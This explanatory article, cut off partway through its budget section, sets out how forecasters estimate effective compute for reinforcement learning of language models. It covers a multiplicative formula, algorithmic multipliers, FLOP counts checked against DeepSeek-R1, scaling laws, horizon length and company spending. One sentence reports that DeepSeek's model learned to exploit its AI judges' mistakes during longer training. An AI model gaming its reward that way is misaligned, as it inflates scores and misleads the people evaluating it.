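# Forecasting the effective compute available for reinforcement learning

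## What is being forecast, and the formula behind it

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers train it rather than writing out its behaviour as rules, and this training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. It has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it according to the rewards its attempts receive.

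Forecasters estimate how much computation ("compute" for short) the second stage will receive over the next few years, and how much improved methods will increase what that compute can achieve. The basic method is to break the quantity into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. The result can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models read and write text as tokens, short chunks that are often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of changing these numbers bit by bit until the output improves. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Engineers also quote the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Here FLOP always means a count.)

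A model processes each token by multiplying and adding with its parameters, so the compute required grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The usual rule of thumb for training is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Why RL compute became a question of its own

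In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly. The average error is the pretraining loss. RL scores whole attempts. The model receives, say, a mathematics problem and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A checker marks the answer right or wrong, and the algorithm makes the kind of output that led to right answers more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct answers, not for good intermediate steps.

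The two stages need separate accounts because pretraining loss, the usual measure of the first, does not depend on RL at all, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026).

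Before late 2024, forecasters could ignore RL with little loss of accuracy because companies spent so little on it. OpenAI's o1 changed that. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reported that o1 kept improving with more RL compute and with more time to think before answering. On a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement also said that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", so forecasters could not simply apply their pretraining forecasts to RL.

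o1 interested forecasters because its RL stage seems to have used so little compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new method rather than to a lot more training compute. A stage that improves a model with little compute has room to be scaled up, and OpenAI did scale it up. Soon afterwards it announced o3 with a chart showing ten times the training compute of o1, almost certainly meaning RL compute.

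That pace could not last, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains. RL is part of total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year, so RL can grow much faster than the total only while it is a small part of it. If RL starts at 1% of the compute of the largest runs and grows tenfold every four months while the total grows fourfold a year, it reaches the size of the total in about ten months. From there it can grow only as fast as the total. Extrapolating from the early RL runs would therefore have greatly overestimated later RL compute, and extrapolating from total compute would have missed RL's faster growth before it caught up.

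### Physical and effective compute

Physical compute is the number of operations that chips perform. It is a poor guide to progress over several years because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a stated base year. OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that a FLOP becomes more useful over time, so a FLOP in 2019 achieved more than a FLOP in 2012.

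The comparison comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which gave the concept its standard form. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They retrained a series of later models, stopped each one when it reached AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations used. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. That ratio is an algorithmic multiplier, the number of times less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one.

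They then made an estimate that they labelled as more speculative than the rest. Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute of the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the multiplier for AlexNet-level accuracy reached 25. They multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Effective compute here means the compute it would have taken to reach 2018's capabilities by scaling up the methods of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

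Multiplying 300,000 by 25 assumes that gains on a modest image task, which researchers had worked on for years, carry over to the largest runs in the world. That isn't guaranteed. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the frontier, partly because they saw faster gains in machine translation. The number also depends on the reference point. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the 44 would have been 30.

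### The formula

Applied to RL at a single company, the method gives this:

**effective RL compute = yearly compute spending × fraction for one final run × RL share × peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic multiplier**

The first five factors give physical compute, and the sixth converts it into effective compute. The table defines each one and includes an invented forecast and an invented outcome.

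| Factor | Meaning | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute spending | What the company pays in a year for the use of chips and data centres | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Fraction for one final run | The part of that spending that goes into training one released model, as distinct from experiments, failed runs and serving customers | 5% | 7.5% |
| RL share | The fraction of the final run's physical compute that goes to RL | 40% | 60% |
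| Peak FLOP per dollar | The operations a dollar of chip time would buy if the chips always ran at top speed | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation | The fraction of that top speed that the workload achieves | 25% | 37.5% |
| Algorithmic multiplier | How many times less compute current methods need than those of the base year | 3 | 4.5 |

In the forecast column, $10 billion a year leaves $500 million for the final run, of which $200 million goes to RL. At 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and 25% utilisation, that $200 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

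Every entry in the outcome column is 1.5 times its forecast. Each error would look modest on its own, but six of them multiply to a factor of about 11, which brings the outcome to 3.4 × 10²⁷. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each factor is off by 1.5 in a random direction, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 2.7. So whether the errors share a direction matters about as much as how big they are.

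(One technicality. The RL share counts operations, so the utilisation in the formula has to be the average over the whole final run. A forecaster who prefers to use the utilisation of RL alone needs RL's share of chip time instead. Mixing the two conventions introduces an error before any forecasting has begun.)

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied spending growth of about 2.6-fold a year by growth in FLOP per dollar of about 1.35-fold to get 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute. This shortcut works only while the other factors stay constant, and RL's share of compute has changed a lot.

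### Cotra's factors, and what went wrong with them

The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra tried to forecast when someone would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The report treats compute as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. It compares the compute such a system would need with the compute a developer could buy. Cotra based guesses about the compute needed on biology, for instance on the computing power of the human brain.

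On the supply side, Cotra multiplied the money a developer would be willing to spend on one run by the number of FLOP a dollar would buy. The report assumed that from 2025 spending would double every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half. It treated algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the compute required. This choice does not affect the forecast date, since dividing the requirement by ten has the same effect as multiplying the supply by ten. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy instead combined compute and the quality of algorithms into one measure, called effective compute, and the formula above follows this convention.

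According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecasts in Cotra's report were close for spending and hardware prices but not for algorithms. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, that difference alone compounds to a factor of about 65.

Cotra started from the rate in the AlexNet study and lowered it, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system. Cotra acknowledged in the report that this component had received the least thought of the four main ones. Retrospectives disagree about the size of the overall error. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year against an expected 3.6-fold, while *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which reruns Davidson's later model with newer data, puts it at about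 12-fold against 2.5-fold. The forecasts were too low in both comparisons, and most of Cotra's error came from one factor.

### Writing progress into a scaling law

Hernandez and Brown's multiplier came from six models and one task. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), wanted one for language models, and estimated it statistically from about 230 of them. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

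L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token become more valuable with time by replacing N and D with an effective model size N·e^(at) and an effective amount of data D·e^(bt), where t is the number of years since the base year and a and b are yearly rates of improvement. Fitting the equation to models from different years gives estimates of a and b.

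Physical compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6ND·e^((a+b)t), and the algorithmic multiplier is e^((a+b)t). The growth rates of effective model size and effective data add together. If better methods doubled effective model size every 30 months and effective data every 15 months, effective compute would double every 10 months from algorithms alone.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their fit from 2014 to 2023 and got a multiplier of about 22,000. Physical compute had grown roughly a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. They rightly had some doubts about the extrapolation. They never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and some methods help large models much more than small ones, so no single multiplier is right at every scale.

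A more basic difficulty for RL is that Ho and colleagues measured progress only in pretraining, using loss, which RL does not lower. An algorithmic multiplier for RL has to refer to some other fixed result, such as a score on a set of programming tasks, and its value may depend on which tasks the forecaster picks. Redwood Research guesses that most of the methods that improved pretraining will also help RL, but calls this very unclear.

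RL needs environments, the tasks and checkers that a model practises on. The same piece discusses an awkward case, in which a company pays people to build thousands of them and its models improve. Redwood Research would rather not count this as algorithmic progress, because environments, like hardware, accumulate as a company spends money, and they don't multiply the value of each FLOP as a better algorithm would. The formula has no separate factor for environments. A shortage of them fits most naturally in the RL share, because a company that runs out of useful tasks has little reason to give RL more compute.

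### Affording, using and gaining

People often confuse three questions about RL compute: how much a company could afford, how much it will use, and how much capability that compute will produce. The formula covers the first two, with different inputs. To estimate what a company could afford, a forecaster enters the largest final run the company could pay for and an RL share near 100%. To estimate what it will use, the forecaster enters the values that seem most likely.

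The gap between these can be large. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies were working quickly to raise spending on the RL stage to "hundreds of millions and billions" (quoted by Epoch AI). In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL. At the chip prices in Epoch AI's article, 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $200 million, so for most of those models, both stages together cost less than the billions that Amodei had mentioned for RL alone. The largest models may well have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of them.

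Someone could forecast effective RL compute exactly and still know little about what the resulting model can do. Predicting capability requires separate evidence from learning curves that relate compute to test scores. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves exam and contest results by very roughly one standard deviation of human performance.

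## Counting the compute of one run: model size, attempt length and number of attempts

In RL, a model learns from attempts, so a budget in FLOP is of little use to a forecaster until it is converted into a number of attempts. A forecaster can also work out how many FLOP a published run used from its number of attempts. Both calculations require the number of FLOP per attempt.

### Eight FLOP per parameter per token

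Many large models today are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. These 37 billion active parameters determine the compute per token, while the rest take up memory but add no arithmetic.

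Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training on that token takes about 6 more, with 2 for a forward pass over the finished attempt and about 4 for a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Pretraining also takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning adds the 2 for generation because the model writes its own training text.

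The forward pass is run twice because generation and training usually run as separate programs, and generation does not keep the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an RL system with separate modules for generating attempts, scoring them and training on them. When a module finishes, the system moves that module's copy of the model out of the chips' memory to make room.

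This gives the basic count:

**FLOP per run ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × attempts**

At 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for an attempt of 20,000 tokens, so a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for about 600 million attempts. If the model is four times larger and its attempts are ten times longer, each attempt uses forty times as much compute, and the same budget is enough for about 16 million.

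"Tokens per attempt" should include the text the model reads as well as the text it writes. This hardly matters in DeepSeek's mathematics tasks, where questions average 122 tokens and answers run to thousands. But in a long programming task, the files and error messages the model reads can make up much of the attempt.

### What raises and lowers the eight

The factor of 8 applies when the model trains once on every attempt and an automatic check supplies the reward using little compute. Real runs differ from this, but a forecaster can add up the differences if each extra model is the same size as the one being trained.

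| Operation | FLOP per active parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Generating the attempt | 2 |
| Training on it once | 6 |
| Comparing it with a reference model | +2 |
| Having an AI judge read it | +2 |
| Each further round of training on it | +6 |
| Discarding it before training | −6 |

A reference model is a frozen copy of the model from earlier in training. The algorithm compares the probabilities that the current model and the frozen copy give each token and penalises large differences, which keeps the model from changing too much at once. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

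AI judges score work that has no checkable answer, such as essays. A judge that only reads the attempt and outputs a score adds 2, and one that writes out its own reasoning first adds more. DeepSeek mostly avoided the expense. It used fixed rules to mark mathematics and code, and in the last RL stage for R1 it brought in AI judges only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. (Cost was not the main reason. With longer training the model learned to exploit the judges' mistakes.)

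Some algorithms also train a second network, the value model, to predict how well an attempt will go. If it is as large as the main model, training it adds at least another 6 floating-point operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek chose an algorithm without a value model. Instead, the main model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16.

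Training repeatedly on the same attempts can raise the count much further. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small networks on video games with an algorithm that used the compute of 23 forward passes per game step, compared with 4 in the basic count for a language model. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained on each attempt only once.

Discarding attempts, by contrast, lowers the average compute per attempt. If all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, none differs from the average and the model has nothing to learn from them, so a company can drop them and save the 6 units of compute that training on each one would use. If it drops half of all attempts, the average compute per attempt falls from 8 units to 5, but the compute for each attempt that the model learns from rises to 10. A forecaster therefore has to know whether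 a company is reporting all attempts or only those the model learned from.

The count also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. According to Epoch AI, attention takes as much compute as the parameters do once a token has about 50,000 others before it in Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, but only about 5,000 in V3. In attempts of 20,000 tokens, where the average token has 10,000 before it, attention would therefore add about 20% to the compute for generation in the Llama model and about 200% in V3. Compute thus grows faster than attempt length, by an amount that depends on the model's design.

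Excluding unusual algorithms like the one in the game experiments, these corrections change the 8 to a value between 5 and 20. That is about a factor of two in either direction, which is small compared with the forecast's other uncertainties.

Some of these operations also matter legally. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's recitals count all activities meant to improve the model before release toward this total, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL fits that description, and so does generating the attempts that the model trains on. It is less clear whether discarded attempts should count. The threshold refers to physical compute, so a company that finds a method twice as efficient can train a better model without getting any closer to the threshold.

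### Checking the count against DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek has published enough detail to count the compute of a real run. The simplest case is R1-Zero, which the company trained from V3 with RL alone, before it built R1 in several stages.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. The average length is harder to pin down, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives it only as a curve that rises during training. Epoch AI read an early version of that curve as about 4,000 tokens on average. With that figure, the run took

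8 × 37 billion × 4,000 × 5.3 million ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because attempts became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and because the reference model and attention add compute. 10²² FLOP is a reasonable round number. Even if every attempt had run to the limit, the basic count would be only about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

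Epoch AI estimated that this run used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundred times the basic count and ten times that ceiling. Its formula was almost the same, though its factor of 8 consisted of 4 for generation, including V3's compute-heavy attention, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. The estimate was higher because Epoch AI assumed far more attempts per step. DeepSeek had not yet published that number, so Epoch AI took the settings from one of the company's earlier projects, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. That makes 65,536 attempts per step, whereas the real number was 512. Epoch AI called this assumption the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation, but the alternative it considered would have changed the result only by a factor of two.

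Epoch AI's estimate in dollars was much closer. It put the whole cost of turning V3 into R1 at around $1 million. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000 in the supplement to a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. That figure assumes the same price of $2 per hour for each chip and includes $202,000 for R1-Zero. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about three times too high in dollars and about a hundred times too high in operations. The dollar estimate was closer because Epoch AI also assumed that the chips ran at a much higher fraction of their peak speed than they did, which largely cancelled the error in operations.

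The formula was correct here, but the inputs were wrong. An outsider can often find out or infer a model's size and the length of its attempts. But the company chooses the number of attempts internally, and that number can differ a hundredfold between two of its projects. A forecaster who starts from a budget doesn't have to guess the number of attempts, because the budget fixes the total FLOP. Mistakes about model size or attempt length then change only the forecaster's estimate of how many attempts were made.

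### How the best model size grows with the budget

A company can spend a fixed RL budget on a large model that makes few attempts or a small one that makes many. A very small model cannot learn the task well however much it practises, and a very large one hardly gets to practise. The best size lies in between, and it grows with the budget. Researchers call this relationship parameter scaling and usually describe it with a power law:

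best model size ∝ (compute)ᵃ

If the exponent a is 0.5, a budget 100 times larger should go to a model 10 times larger that trains on 10 times as much experience. If a is 0.8, the model should be about 40 times larger and train on only 2.5 times as much experience. For pretraining, the most careful measurement of a gave about 0.5.

Hilton and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted the exponent for RL. They first had to solve a measurement problem. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but the score in a game need not rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill in aiming and dodging to reach a score of 5 or 10 and not much more to get from there to 15 or 20. So they measured performance in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the smallest amount of compute with which any model size in the same family reaches the same score. By this measure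 the best achievable performance grows smoothly with compute by definition, and they could study how model size and experience contribute to it. They found that the results fit

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^p + (E₀/E)^q

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters, E the number of steps the agent takes in the game, and the other letters are constants. The best model size then grows as compute to the power q/(p + q). If p is large, a small increase in size removes most of the handicap of being small, so extra budget should go mostly to experience.

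Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three simple games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games, about 0.76 for Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. They cautioned against taking these values literally, because they had not trained some of the larger models for long enough and had taken results for different budgets from points along the same training run. An accurate measurement may need a separate run for each budget. For language models, an early measurement using a similar shortcut gave 0.73, and a later, more careful one gave 0.5. Hilton and colleagues thought every exponent might turn out near 0.5 if measured carefully enough, but called their evidence inconclusive.

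Newer results lend this some support. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, repeated the exercise at Google DeepMind with more attention to tuning and, above all, to prediction. They used a single algorithm, A2C, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through the levels of a dungeon. For each of several budgets they trained models of different sizes, ten times each, and found the best size. It grew as compute to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. (They measured size in FLOP per frame of the game rather than in parameters.)

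Zheng and colleagues then tested their fits on runs ten times larger than any they had used for fitting. The predicted best model size was 31% too high for StarPilot and 3% too high for Craftax, and in both games a model of the predicted size performed nearly as well as the best one. Performance was harder to predict because the game score extrapolated poorly, so they switched to an Elo rating, as in chess. Agents played the same levels, and the higher score counted as a win. The Elo predictions worked well at ten times the compute, but at a hundred times, both agents fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings, which is worth about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning.

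In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were replacing one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned that entering the dungeon gives more reward. Replacing a skill takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model would have benefited during the switch from having seen more of the game. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment.

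How much of this carries over to language models? Probably not the exponents.

The largest game runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of an RL budget of 10²⁵. Over that range, the best model size grows about 400 times if it scales with compute to the power 0.44, and about 8,000 times if the exponent is 0.65. A language model is also already pretrained when RL begins, at a size the company chose with pretraining and the cost of serving customers in mind. A game agent uses one forward pass per move, while a language model can write a hundred tokens or ten thousand before it answers, so attempt length is a third quantity to trade off against model size and number of attempts.

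The qualitative findings are more useful. A larger budget should probably go to both a larger model and more experience. The right balance depends heavily on the task. Hilton and colleagues found that, for a network of the same size, Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as the digit task.

### Horizon length

Part of that difference may come from how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance. Ajeya Cotra made this a central quantity in her 2020 report and called it the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. The horizon might be the length of a sentence if the task is to judge whether that sentence is true, or years if the task is to run a company.

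Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. According to Epoch AI, the report considered horizons from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years). The training data required, and therefore the compute, grows in proportion to the horizon. Cotra's estimates for transformative AI centred on about 10³² FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

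Hilton and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea with the digits. The agent received its reward immediately after each label, but they varied the horizon, the number of earlier actions over which the algorithm spread the credit, up to about 256. Most of those actions had nothing to do with the reward, so crediting them added noise that took more data to average out. The experience needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Compute therefore grows in proportion to the horizon only once the horizon is long enough to make the fixed amount negligible. They couldn't tell whether that happens in realistic tasks, and their toy task left out the difficulty of discovering a good strategy.

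For language models, a longer horizon increases the compute needed for each piece of feedback. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, using 6 FLOP per active parameter. An RL attempt of 20,000 tokens with a single reward at the end uses 160,000 FLOP per active parameter, about 27,000 times as much.

If RL needed as many pieces of feedback as pretraining does, it would take an impractical amount of compute. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the same number of attempts at 4,000 tokens each would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero needed only 5.3 million attempts to go from 15.6% to 77.9% on a school mathematics competition. Pretraining had already done most of the learning at a horizon of one token. This is good evidence against applying a long horizon to all of training, but weaker evidence about tasks that take days or weeks, where pretraining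 may help less and each attempt takes far more compute.

Long attempts also take time, because a model writes one token after another. R1-Zero made 8,192 attempts in each of 650 rounds, and the run took about 198 hours, or 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. The longest attempts may have determined how long the run took. Buying more chips lets a company make more attempts at once but doesn't make a single attempt finish sooner.

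### How large the models will be

Past trends are a poor guide to model size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes how models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then shrank. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters in total and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Models shrank because companies had far more customers to serve than they had expected, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Companies had also learned that smaller models trained on more data make better use of compute. Reasoning models, which generate many tokens for each one the customer sees, strengthened the case for small models. Erdil expected growth to resume and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

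Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, has projected the sizes of the largest models to 2031 based on chip memory. Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory on each pass through the model, so the time this takes limits how large the model can be at a given speed. Nesov assumes that companies aim to serve each user up to 80 tokens per second, and that a technique for guessing several tokens ahead yields three tokens per pass. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds. He also assumes that half of the memory holds parameters, at 4 bits each, and the other half holds the record of users' conversations. Under these assumptions, a model can span two racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which together hold about 27 trillion parameters, or four racks of the faster Rubin chips, which together hold about 83 trillion.

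These figures are upper limits on model size, because a company also needs enough compute to pretrain a model that large. Nesov combines the memory limits with estimates of future training compute, and the table gives the results in trillions of parameters.

| Year | Ceiling from memory | Projected total | Projected active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20–27 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 83 | 30 | 3.8 |
| 2028 | 442 | 240 | 7.9 |
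| 2029 | 1,700 | 650 | 22 |
| 2030 | 2,900 | 790 | 26 |
| 2031 | 2,900 or more | 1,400 | 48 |

The projected totals stay below the ceilings throughout, so the sizes depend more on training compute than on memory. The jump in 2028 comes mainly from Nesov's assumption that models use one in eight of their parameters for each token until 2027 and one in thirty from 2028, because the new racks have room for the extra parameters.

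Only the active parameters matter for RL, and their projected number depends strongly on an assumption about data. Nesov assumes that companies have 200 trillion distinct tokens for pretraining. When a model would ideally train on more, the company repeats some data and also makes the model larger than it otherwise would. With unlimited data, the 2031 model would need only 12 trillion active parameters instead of 48 trillion. Nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, so this assumption alone makes the compute per attempt uncertain by a factor of four. The projection also relies on Nvidia delivering several generations of chips on schedule.

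Most released models will be much smaller than the largest one. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train provides a rough check. At Nesov's ratio of 120 training tokens per active parameter, those models would have at most about 370 billion active parameters, less than a third of the projection for 2026. A forecaster should therefore decide early whether to forecast the largest model or a typical one.

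If the largest models grow from 1.3 trillion active parameters in 2026 to 48 trillion in 2031, an attempt of a given length will take 37 times as much compute. RL compute would have to grow 37-fold to keep the number of attempts constant, and 370-fold if attempts also became ten times longer.

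## Estimating the budget for one training run

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a single model, but outsiders know a fair amount about what the companies spend in total. Forecasters therefore start from a company's total compute. They estimate the share that goes to research rather than to serving customers, then the share of research compute that goes to final runs, and then the share of final-run compute that goes to one model. Each estimate has less evidence behind it than the one before. The product of these three shares is the second factor in the formula, the fraction for one final run.

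### Total compute

OpenAI is the only leading company that has disclosed its capacity over several years, measured as the electrical power of the data centres it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so Epoch AI converts power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.7 million.

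OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026 (Josh You, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic's spending has grown faster, from a smaller base. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a later analysis by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year over the same period.

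A forecaster can check the $16 billion total against OpenAI's chip count. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing $16 billion by the number of hours those chips could run in a year gives about $2 per chip-hour, which is an ordinary rental price. The total is therefore probably right to within about 30%, which is much more accurate than any of the later estimates in the calculation.

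How long these totals can keep growing so fast depends partly on how much of the world's compute the companies already use, which you estimated in May 2026. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but data centres take months to install them, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20% to 30% of those. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used a lot of it to serve cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements. You concluded the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the total.

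OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so they have room to grow faster than the industry for a while. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, reaching about 80% within five years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock also grows at that rate, and the two companies still grow fourfold, they reach 80% in about three years.

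After that they can grow only about as fast as chip production. You calculates that continued fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Fourfold growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for 2027 but a poor one for 2030. Over five years, it gives about ten times as much compute as 2.5-fold annual growth.

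### Research and customers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research, including final training runs, and serving customers. Research got a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, or about $6.6 billion, which would make its research share about 60%.

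The research share could easily fall. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times the $9 billion or so with which it began the year, and serving those customers takes chips. If the research share dropped from a half to a third, the budget for final runs would shrink by a third, even if total spending stayed the same.

### Final runs and everything else

Besides training the models they release, companies use research compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute. In *Final training runs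 account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to repeat the estimate for those two companies.

The documents gave the total for research compute, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, each over a period of twelve months. Denain and Wu compared this with the cost of the models that each company released over a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before it releases the model. They calculated the cost of each model from its training compute:

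cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

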